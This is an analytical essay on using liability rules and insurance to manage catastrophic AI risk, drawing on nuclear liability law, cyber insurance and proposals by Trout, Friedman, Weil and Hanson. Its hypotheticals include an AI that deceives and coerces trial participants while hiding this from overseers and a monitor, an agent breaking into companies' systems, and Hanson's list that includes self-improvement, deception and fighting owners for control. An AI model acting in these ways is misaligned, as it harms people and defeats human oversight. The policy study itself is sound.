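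The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of a very large accident. In the $30 billion example, $13.7 billion falls above the cap. If a reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, fair insurance for that part would cost $1.4 million a year, more than the average premium for a one-reactor site. At 1 in a million, it would cost less than $14,000. People who disagree about the subsidy may be disagreeing about this probability, which nobody can measure well.

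They may also be comparing the Act with different alternatives. Suppose a company has one reactor, $500 million of insurance and $5 billion of other assets. Without the Act, victims of the $30 billion accident could collect at most $5.5 billion, and the company would lose everything. With the Act, they could collect $16.3 billion, but the company would pay only $166 million of it. The Act roughly triples the compensation and cuts the company's potential loss to victims by about 97%.

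Companies have repeatedly told Congress that they would probably leave the nuclear industry without some limit on liability. This doesn't show whether the cap is justified, though supporters take it as proof that the cap is necessary. Companies might leave because reactors are not worth their full cost, or because fear of ruin puts them off even worthwhile projects.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

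Japanese law makes a nuclear operator strictly liable for the damage it causes, with no cap on the amount. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

Japanese law required ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima Daiichi site, about $1.1 billion at 2019 exchange rates. Private insurance excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government paid this amount under a separate agreement. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, around 80 times the required cover. Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage from the accident at more than $200 billion.

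TEPCO could not have paid that and survived. The government could have let it fail, but TEPCO supplied electricity to the Tokyo region, and tens of thousands of evacuees were waiting for compensation. In 2011 the government created a fund that gives TEPCO money to pay victims. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies repay the fund through yearly contributions over decades. In 2012 the state also took a controlling stake in TEPCO.

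Japan ended up with a system like the American one, in which rival operators contribute to the cost of one company's accident and the government provides further backing. The American owners had agreed to their share in advance, while Japan's had to accept theirs after the disaster. Unlimited liability had some effect, since TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment, but the full compensation promised by law still depended on the government.

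A similar accident would also strain the American scheme. The Congressional Research Service calculates that releases from three reactors at one site would raise the liability limit to $47.8 billion, still far below Fukushima's $90 billion. Each reactor owner could owe $74 million a year per reactor. Arceneaux and colleagues found that above $50 million, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. Every reactor in Japan was out of operation by May 2012. If American reactors also closed after an accident, their owners would owe these payments while losing the income from their reactors.

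### The risk a state carries without charging for it

Trout argues that a government cannot credibly promise to let an essential industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. It is therefore already exposed to the risk, even if no law requires it to pay. A government that would cover all losses above the cap has taken on their expected cost, which is what a fair insurance premium would have covered. If it charges the operator nothing, taxpayers bear that cost.

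After 1982, the American government no longer had to pay up to $500 million for an accident at a large reactor, but Congress had already promised to act if damage exceeded the cap. The private cover also relies partly on the state, because federal reinsurance helps American Nuclear Insurers include terrorism in its policies. Without that reinsurance, the pool would probably replace the separate limit for each site with a single limit for the whole industry.

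A charge for the state's guarantee could compensate taxpayers for the risk, though a fixed charge like the old fee would not make operators more careful. A formal guarantee would also give a company's lenders and shareholders less reason to worry about its safety than if they only suspected that the government would rescue it.

Trout limits the argument about government finances to disasters that a government survives, since extinction would leave the state as judgment-proof as the company.

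### Borrowing the nuclear model for AI

Several proposals for AI similarly combine private insurance, shared funds and government support. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) would require frontier developers to buy private liability insurance, create an industry-run pool for recurring losses, and have the federal government reinsure the most extreme losses. Price-Anderson's shared layer instead covers accidents too large for private insurance. Stetler's plan would therefore use public money to support the part of the risk that American reactor owners now share.

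*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that catastrophic AI risks may need arrangements such as a mutual insurer for frontier developers and government backstops. Friedman would make rival developers share liability that one of them could not pay. Trout's 2024 paper keeps the federal indemnity fee but bases it on estimated risk instead of a fixed formula.

Sharing the cost among AI developers would work differently because there are so few of them. If five companies split the bill equally, the one responsible would pay 20 cents of each extra dollar of damage, whereas the owner of a single reactor pays one cent. That would give the company more reason to be careful and its rivals more reason to monitor it. But each company would have to be able to pay a much larger share. Raising the $15 billion that reactor owners have promised would take $3 billion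 from each developer, which the largest could probably afford. A $1 trillion accident would take $200 billion from each, and investors might abandon all five companies as soon as it happened.

Price-Anderson also took 25 years to shift the government's original promise to pay onto the industry, and this depended on more reactors being built whose owners could share the cost. Frontier AI may not gain many more developers, so a government that expected to withdraw its support in the same way could end up providing that support indefinitely. Trout recommends an expiry date for any AI scheme so that lawmakers have to reconsider it. For much the same reason, Arceneaux and colleagues recommended extending Price-Anderson for only ten years, but Congress extended it for forty.

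## Insurance for frontier AI developers

AI has no equivalent of the reactor scheme. Frontier developers buy the same kinds of insurance as other technology companies, and insurers designed those policies for accidents much smaller than an AI catastrophe.

### What ordinary policies cover in late 2026

Trout identifies three kinds of policy that might pay for harm done by an AI system. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers a developer whose product fails a customer, such as when an AI agent puts a bug in the customer's code. Commercial general liability insurance pays for bodily injury and physical property damage, which matters once somebody builds a model into a machine. A few cyber policies might pay if a model created a security hole.

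Until recently these policies rarely mentioned AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". American courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. In 2025 brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the harm AI had done so far, such as copyright violations.

Insurers are now excluding generative AI from some general liability policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). One of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" a model that can generate content such as text, images or code. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative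 AI exclusions in force and no replacement cover on sale from state-licensed insurers. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) warned that brokers might not have noticed the gaps in cover.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line. A human inspector might miss one faulty unit, but the system could pass an entire faulty run and produce thousands of identical claims. Insurers faced a similar problem with hacking about 20 years ago. They excluded it from ordinary policies and then sold separate cyber insurance, and something like this has begun for AI. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout lists start-ups working on AI cover, including Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs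 Trout. So far the new products cover small and medium-sized accidents.

The new exclusions matter less for catastrophes, most of which ordinary policies already exclude. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If somebody used a model to black out a region's power grid, the developer's insurers could probably refuse to pay even if the policy never mentioned AI. Policies also limit the payment for any one error, so with a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer would pay only $5 million for a data breach that led to 50 lawsuits.

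When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list a wide range of risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But Sellers reported that insurance had already failed to cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has also promised indemnities with no upper limit (*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

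### Whether a developer could pay $20 billion

Trout tested whether frontier developers are judgment-proof by asking what would happen if a court ordered one to pay $20 billion, which Trout estimates is the most that commercial insurance could cover for a single company. The largest single liability policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, so a company that held several might have cover in the low tens of billions.

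Insurers have far more money than that, but the limits on their policies add up to many times what they hold. American property and casualty insurers have a surplus (their assets minus what they expect to owe) of about $1.1 trillion and collect about $0.9 trillion a year in premiums. If a typical premium is 2% to 3% of the sum insured, as Trout assumes, their policy limits total $30 trillion to $45 trillion. A $20 billion loss would use up about 2% of the surplus, while a $1 trillion loss would use up nearly all of it and leave little for claims from hurricanes and car crashes.

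In mid-2025 Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay $20 billion, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that small start-ups such as Mistral could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, but it was losing billions of dollars a year and might not have had $20 billion at hand. Anthropic, valued near $60 billion, would probably have gone bankrupt if it had to pay that much, unless its investors agreed to put in more.

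Anthropic could now easily pay a $20 billion judgment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, so the judgment would take about 15% of it. After the first day of trading in November 2026, the stock market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, about 29 times the figure Trout used.

That valuation makes Anthropic look able to pay for a much larger disaster than it could. A company's market value is the total price of its shares, which belong to investors. To pay victims out of that value, the company would have to borrow, sell parts of its business or persuade somebody to buy new shares.

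Suppose a court ordered a company with Anthropic's cash and market value to pay $1 trillion. It could pay $131 billion in cash and try to raise the other $869 billion by selling new shares. If investors still thought the company was worth $1.75 trillion before the payment, the sale could work, although the new investors would own more than half of the company. But if the accident had cut that value below $1 trillion, a fall of about 43%, no share price would attract buyers, because after the payment even the entire company would be worth less than the $869 billion they had put in.

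An accident that did $1 trillion of damage would probably cause such a fall. Customers might leave, and a government might order the company to switch its models off. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim damages for broken contracts and compete with the accident's victims for its remaining assets.

A high share price is still much better as a deterrent than as a source of compensation, because the owners would lose the full value of their shares.

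### What a yearly premium changes

Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the main reason to make developers buy insurance. The largest developers can already pay any claim small enough for insurers to cover.

For a larger claim, insurance would add little to the firm's incentive to take precautions. In the first section's example, a firm with $100 billion to lose would save only $0.5 billion a year by spending $2 billion to halve its 1% chance of a $1 trillion accident. If the firm also had to buy $20 billion of insurance that paid only after its own money ran out, as Weil prefers, a fair premium would be $200 million a year, and the precaution would cut it to $100 million. The firm would then save $0.6 billion in total, still far less than the precaution's $2 billion cost.

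Trout's argument for insurance depends more on when the firm has to pay. Executives who expect to leave within a few years can ignore liability for a rare accident that may never happen, but not a premium due this year. Start-up founders may also be too optimistic about their systems, and a company in a race may fear falling behind more than a lawsuit. An insurer does not profit if its customer wins the race, so it has less reason to play down the danger.

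This can make a developer more careful, but it depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a developer faces a 4% chance each year of a $2 billion claim, and a safety programme costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The programme is worth having, because it reduces expected claims by $40 million a year. The table shows what the developer would save by adopting it, assuming that any insurance covers the whole claim at a fair price:

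| The developer's situation | Yearly saving from the programme | Does it adopt the programme? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and it judges the risk correctly | $40 million | Yes |
| No insurance, and it thinks the risk is a tenth of what it is | $4 million | No |
| Insurance with a premium based on the risk | $40 million | Yes |
| Insurance with a premium based on revenue | Nothing | No |

Insurance therefore helps if the developer underestimates the danger and the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If the premium depends only on revenue, insurance creates moral hazard, and a developer that would have paid for the programme no longer does. Weil's arrangement avoids this problem because the developer loses its own money first.

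A premium based on revenue can still affect how much business a company does. A developer that earned half as much from its models would pay half the premium, as with a tax. Economists distinguish between a firm's level of care and its level of activity. For a driver, these are how carefully they drive and how many miles they drive. Trout thinks competition pushes AI companies to release systems too quickly and too widely, so even a crude premium could do some good by making such releases more expensive, provided it was large enough for the company to notice.

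### A mandate that needs a new insurer

A developer that underestimates a risk won't insure against it voluntarily, so Trout wants the law to require insurance. Whether the requirement achieved anything would depend on its details.

Trout warns against a mandate that would require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI harm, and under which insurers could add exclusions. Existing insurers would compete to sell these policies and would exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, so they would still pay for their own accidents and nobody outside the company would have examined the risk.

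Trout would instead place the requirement on the few developers at the very frontier. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for a short list of catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude critical infrastructure failure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Insurers would also need a strong financial rating, and the law would bar captive insurers that insure only their owner.

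No insurer sells this cover now. In conversations with Trout, insurers suggested that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of the premiums they collect, so a price of 6% to 10% would make sense if they put the chance of a total loss between 2.4% and 6% a year. They may think the chance is lower and be charging extra for their uncertainty.

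Trout's mandate would thus require about four times as much cover as the market seems willing to sell. Trout hopes this shortage would give developers a strong reason to create a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to its members. If developers failed to agree on one, the state could force existing insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that would probably charge more.

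One advantage of a mutual is that developers, who employ most of the people who understand frontier models, could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators have done. Another is that it would have no competitors, so it could pay for safety research without the risk that a rival would use the results to offer its customers a lower price. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly spend more on preventing losses.

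The premium would have little effect on the largest developers. Even if someone would sell $2 billion of cover at 6% to 10%, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so the premium would equal between one and three days of its revenue. A 20% discount for a good safety record would save it at most $40 million. As with the American nuclear pool, the mutual would have more influence through its power to refuse cover, which would stop a developer from operating if insurance were mandatory.

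The mutual's power to refuse insurance would be awkward to use. Its owners would be the refused company's competitors and would gain if that company had to stop, so they might refuse it for the wrong reasons. Or the mutual's managers might never refuse anybody for fear of an antitrust lawsuit.

A mutual with very few members would also resemble the captives that Trout wants to ban. If five developers owned it equally, a $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million, and no money would come from outside the industry unless the mutual bought reinsurance. Inspection by a developer's four rivals would still be worth more than inspection by its own subsidiary.

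Trout also recommends strict liability for the harms the mandate covers. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company against the usual practice in its industry. A single insurer for the whole industry could then reduce its claims by keeping that standard low.

### Layers for different sizes of loss

Large businesses often buy cover as a "tower", a stack of policies from different insurers in which each policy starts to pay when the one below it runs out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.) estimates that towers for businesses that use AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030. Its authors include employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim.

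Their forecast depends on insurers working together. Insurers usually offer limited cover for a new risk, then use the claims records to set better prices. AI systems change too fast for this, because the records describe systems that people no longer use. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share data about incidents and to test AI systems, much as some cyber insurers hire people to try to break into a customer's network.

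Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could damage thousands of insured businesses on the same day. The report advises insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at one of these companies from the towers until somebody can model the risk. For the largest disasters, such as a biological attack, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of control over an AI system, it proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support.

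The private towers would therefore mostly protect businesses that use AI from ordinary failures. Institutions that do not exist yet would have to cover a frontier developer's worst risks. Trout and colleagues give a reason to create them early. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which held up construction projects and kept aircraft on the ground. An AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers again withdrew cover. Keeping cover available could prevent some of that loss even if it never made a developer more careful.

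### What happened with cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that insurance will do very little to make AI safer. They base this on the history of cyber insurance, which raised much the same hopes when it began.

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked and to offer discounts to companies that took them. Insurers could revise their policies every year, while a new regulation might take a decade. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to improve security.

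One reason was poor data. Companies kept many attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods when defences improved. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led to large price rises. Insurers also had a reason not to investigate incidents too closely, because people suing the policyholder might obtain the report and use it in court.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied mainly on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based the price on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before (last row of the table above).

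One event could also hit many customers at once, since companies everywhere use the same few operating systems and cloud providers. Insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to happen again with AI, where there is less data and the systems are harder to assess. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives them some support, citing a 2025 assessment of generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. It failed three and was under strain on five more. CSIS regards the lack of information as the most basic failure, because insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist.

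Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted, and they point out that cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The two views are compatible, because an insurance market, including the one for cyber insurance, can grow large and pay many claims without making its customers any safer.

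Trout accepts that pricing each developer's risk will be difficult but argues that a government agency would have the same problem, because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. A mutual could draw on that expertise. An insurer that cannot calculate the right discount for a precaution can instead require it as a condition of cover, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication. A premium based on revenue would at least discourage developers from expanding too quickly.

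Trout also defends the cyber insurers' record. Two large attacks in 2017 caused heavy insured losses, about $60 million from WannaCry and $3 billion from NotPetya. Insurers still paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. This is good evidence that they could set prices high enough to survive a bad year, but it doesn't address Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that crude prices don't reward policyholders for taking care. They agree that such prices can keep insurers solvent.

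The reply about conditions of cover is stronger, but it depends on somebody knowing which precautions work and checking that the developer has taken them. A specialist insurer with five customers could inspect each of them much more thoroughly than a cyber insurer could inspect thousands, but it may not know what to look for. If nobody can measure how dangerous a frontier model is, a thorough inspection may only confirm that the developer has followed the usual procedures.

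Schwarcz and Wolff would rather regulators required companies to test their systems and report any harm those systems cause. They admit that this will be extremely challenging, for many of the same reasons, but a regulator can order a company to disclose incidents that an insurer might prefer not to know about. California has begun to do something like this with S.B. 53. As Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, the law requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards and does not focus on making them liable for harm. Trout and colleagues also want companies to be required to disclose severe incidents, which would give insurers some of the data they lack.

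### Making rivals pay the rest

An insurance policy pays only up to its limit. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which the surviving companies cover claims against one that fails. Friedman would divide this amount according to how risky each developer is, using a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

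Suppose there are five developers and company A causes $300 billion of damage. A can pay $100 billion, which leaves $200 billion for the others. The formula assigns 40% of that ($80 billion) to B, 30% ($60 billion) to C, 20% ($40 billion) to D and 10% ($20 billion) to E. If all four can pay, the victims receive the full $300 billion instead of the $100 billion they would have collected from A alone.

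A loses no more than before, since it would have lost its $100 billion anyway. The scheme therefore makes A safer only if its rivals intervene. If such an accident had a 1% chance each year, halving that chance would save A an average of $0.5 billion a year and the other four companies $1 billion between them. A would refuse to pay for a $1.2 billion-a-year precaution alone. The five companies together would save $1.5 billion a year, so they should be willing to split the cost. But the other four would have to contribute at least $0.7 billion a year to a competitor's safety.

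Friedman thinks they might do this by sharing safety technology or by agreeing to common standards and outside audits. They could also form a mutual insurer that offered more cover to members with better practices. An antitrust exemption would remove doubt about whether competitors could legally make such agreements. Each company would still be tempted to let the others pay. In this example, E bears only a tenth of the excess and benefits from a safer A even if it contributes nothing.

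The formula has the same weakness as revenue-based premiums. Computing power, model size and revenue measure how large a developer is but are poor measures of how careful it is. A company could reduce its share by shrinking but not by improving its security. The formula would have to account for safety practices to achieve Friedman's aim of rewarding safer firms.

In the simplest version of the scheme Friedman discusses, the prospect of help from rivals would not make a developer less careful, because the rivals would pay nothing until the company responsible had exhausted its own ability to pay. But Friedman worries about bankrupting a company that might be close to a safety breakthrough, or whose staff and technology might pass to a more reckless owner. Lawmakers could therefore have the rivals start paying earlier and treat their money as a loan, which would save the company but also give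 its owners less to fear.

The plan has more trouble with a disaster that frightens investors away from the whole industry. The next table compares two versions of the same $300 billion accident. In one, investors blame only A, and its rivals can still raise money. In the other, they abandon every AI company, and each of the five can raise only a quarter of what it could before. All figures are in billions of dollars:

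| Company | Can pay if investors blame only A | Has to pay | Can pay if investors abandon AI | Has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 160 | 80 | 40 | 110 |
| C | 120 | 60 | 30 | 82.5 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 20 | 55 |
| E | 40 | 20 | 10 | 27.5 |
| **Total** | **500** | **300** | **125** | **300** |

The crash reduces what A can pay, which raises the bill for its rivals from $200 billion to $275 billion, and it also reduces what the rivals can pay. All five companies go bankrupt, and the victims receive $125 billion, which is about 42% of what they are owed but still five times what A could have paid by itself. For a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, even the full $500 billion would cover only about 3% of the damage.

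Diversified companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon would hold up better than companies that depend on AI, because they have other large businesses that would survive a collapse in AI. A scheme that could reach the parent companies' assets would have much more to collect than one that could reach only their AI subsidiaries.

Friedman's scheme would also give the rivals less incentive to watch A. It puts $200 billion of their money at risk if investors blame A alone, but only $100 billion if investors abandon the industry, because that is the most the rivals could then pay. The rivals would already have a strong reason to prevent such an accident, since the crash would reduce the amount they could raise by $300 billion with or without the scheme.

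American nuclear operators were in that position after Three Mile Island. Their own inspection body raised safety standards, but Trout describes how they also protected the industry's reputation by pushing to end a lawsuit. The plant's owner had sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose damaging information about both companies. Other nuclear operators put pressure on them, and they abruptly settled out of court. AI developers that had to pay for one another's accidents would likewise have a motive to make their rivals safer and a motive to keep evidence against them out of court. The second motive could defeat Friedman's scheme, because rivals owe nothing under it until a court has found somebody liable.

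## Punitive damages for near misses

Friedman's scheme makes more companies pay for a catastrophe, but it collects nothing until the catastrophe has happened. Weil wants courts to collect earlier. A dangerous AI system may cause a small accident before it causes a huge one, and its developer can pay for the small one. If that accident is a near miss, meaning it shows a risk of much larger harm, Weil would have courts charge the developer for both the harm done and the harm risked.

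Compensatory damages make up for a victim's losses. Courts can add punitive damages, mostly to punish outrageous conduct. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued for also using them to cover harm that victims don't sue over, as Weil and the host discuss in the AXRP interview. If only one in ten victims sues, compensatory damages make a company pay for a tenth of the harm it does, and punitive damages could make up the rest. Weil extends the idea to victims who could never sue because the disaster would bankrupt the company, close the courts or kill everyone.

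### Pricing a disaster that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

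The same rule would change the calculation for the firm in the first section, which has $100 billion to lose and runs a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. If one of its AI agents broke into other companies' systems and did $100 million of damage, in a way that revealed the larger risk, the firm would owe the $100 million plus punitive damages of $10 billion, which is 1% of $1 trillion. If it had already taken the $2 billion precaution that halves the risk, the punitive damages would be $5 billion. The precaution would then save the firm $5 billion, which is more than it costs, instead of the $0.5 billion it saves without the rule. For simplicity, this assumes that a near miss was certain that year.

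The jury would estimate the risk as it stood when the developer deployed the system. An estimate based on what happened later could be too high, because the accident is evidence that the system was dangerous, or too low, because the developer will probably withdraw the system, which makes a catastrophe less likely. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, would therefore ask what a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer had or should have had. Expert witnesses could list possible routes to catastrophe and use tests to estimate whether the system was capable of taking each one and how likely it was to do so. The total would be a minimum, because the experts would miss some routes.

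Extinction is harder to price. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to an award, which the firm could just about pay. At one in 100,000, the addition would be $800 billion, and the firm would be judgment-proof even for a near miss.

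In almost every American state, damages for a death leave out the value of the life to the person who lost it. Taken literally, this rule would mean no damages for a quick and painless extinction, since it would leave no medical bills and no bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but wants states to change the rule anyway.

### How victims would share the award

When several victims sue, Weil's formula for each one's punitive damages is

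S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is all the payable harm the developer could have expected to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the payable harm.

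Suppose half of the $100 million came from the agent's break-ins and half from a billing error in the same product. Precautions that halved the break-ins would cut the catastrophic risk by 45%, but halving the billing errors would cut it by only 5%:

| Victims | Losses | Elasticity | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies the agent broke into | $50 million | 0.9 | $9 billion |
| Customers with wrong bills | $50 million | 0.1 | $1 billion |

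Without the elasticities, each group would receive $5 billion, and a developer worried about lawsuits would have equal reason to check its bills and to control its agents.

The break-in victims would receive 180 times what they lost. The developer's incentive does not depend on who gets the money, and Weil suggests that some of it could go to others. Some states already take much of a punitive award through taxes, according to *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages*.

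### Why Weil adds strict liability and insurance

A jury can award punitive damages only if the plaintiff wins the case. Ramakrishnan points out that ordinary tort law largely governs frontier AI in the United States until lawmakers regulate it more heavily. A victim would usually have to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe.

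In negligence cases, courts also tend to ignore the biggest decisions, such as whether to do something at all. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making. Weil expects that courts similarly won't ask whether a developer should have built an AI system. Even under product liability, which sounds stricter, a victim who blames a product's design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

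Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Courts already apply strict liability to activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Strict liability would also reward developers for inventing new precautions, while negligence requires only established ones. Weil thinks courts could extend the doctrine to AI without a radical change in the law, but does not expect them to do so by default.

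Like Trout, Weil wants compulsory insurance partly because some developers underestimate the danger. The required cover would grow with a system's dangerous capabilities. Before deploying the system, a developer would have to persuade an insurer, or investors willing to put up the money, that the risk was acceptable.

The amount of insurance available would also determine which risks count towards punitive damages. Weil told AXRP that policies seem to stop at around $10 billion, and he would start by treating larger harms as uninsurable. If a developer managed to buy $100 billion of cover, the threshold could rise to $100 billion, and ordinary damages would deal with harms below it.

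### Hanson's fixed formula

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed something similar a year earlier. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, was concerned with "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. Because foom requires so many things to go wrong, he expects many near misses in which only some of them do. He would make owners strictly liable, require insurance, and set damages with the formula

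D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the owner pays and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier above one, both of which lawmakers would choose. N means something different here from what it means in Weil's formula: it is the number of these eight conditions that helped to cause the harm:

- The AI was self-improving.
- It was agentic, meaning that it pursued goals through its own actions.
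- It had a wide scope of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose M is $10 million and F is 2. If the $100 million break-in involved a wide-ranging agent that deceived people and stole data, four conditions would apply and the owner would owe $110 million × 2⁴, or $1.76 billion. With F at 3, the owner would owe $8.9 billion, and the formula doesn't determine which value of F is right.

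Hanson's fixed sum has an advantage over Weil's formula when an alarming incident does hardly any damage. With F at 2, an incident that met four conditions would cost the owner at least $160 million, even if the victims had lost almost nothing. Under Weil's formula, a victim with tiny losses normally gets a tiny share.

Weil objects that the eight conditions have equal weight and that many are matters of degree, so juries would still have to use their judgement. Two of them, agency and a wide scope of tasks, describe many ordinary AI products in 2026, so routine accidents could cost four times the victims' losses. The formula also leaves out how likely a catastrophe was, so a precaution that halved the risk without changing which conditions were met would not reduce the damages after a near miss.

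The best-known believer in foom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, responded that the scheme might actually help if governments enforced it worldwide.

### The constitutional limit on punitive awards

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a higher standard than negligence. Weil would drop this requirement because a company can impose a huge uninsurable risk without being malicious.

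The constitutional limit on the size of awards is another problem. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man had bought a new car without being told that BMW had repainted it. His loss was $4,000, and the Alabama courts awarded him $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that an award this large violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what other penalties the law set for similar conduct. Zubrzycki (2020) describes the decision as creating a new constitutional right, which appeal courts now protect by reviewing the size of awards afresh.

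*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) tightened the limit. The Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards much above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. It added that when compensation is substantial, an equal amount of punitive damages might be the most the Constitution allows.

For the $100 million break-in, a nine-to-one limit would allow $900 million in punitive damages and a one-to-one limit only $100 million, while Weil's award would be $10 billion. The firm would hit the $900 million ceiling whether its yearly risk of catastrophe was 1% or 0.5%, so halving the risk would not reduce the award.

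Weil notes that some precedents support higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, a group that would include almost everyone an AI catastrophe would kill.

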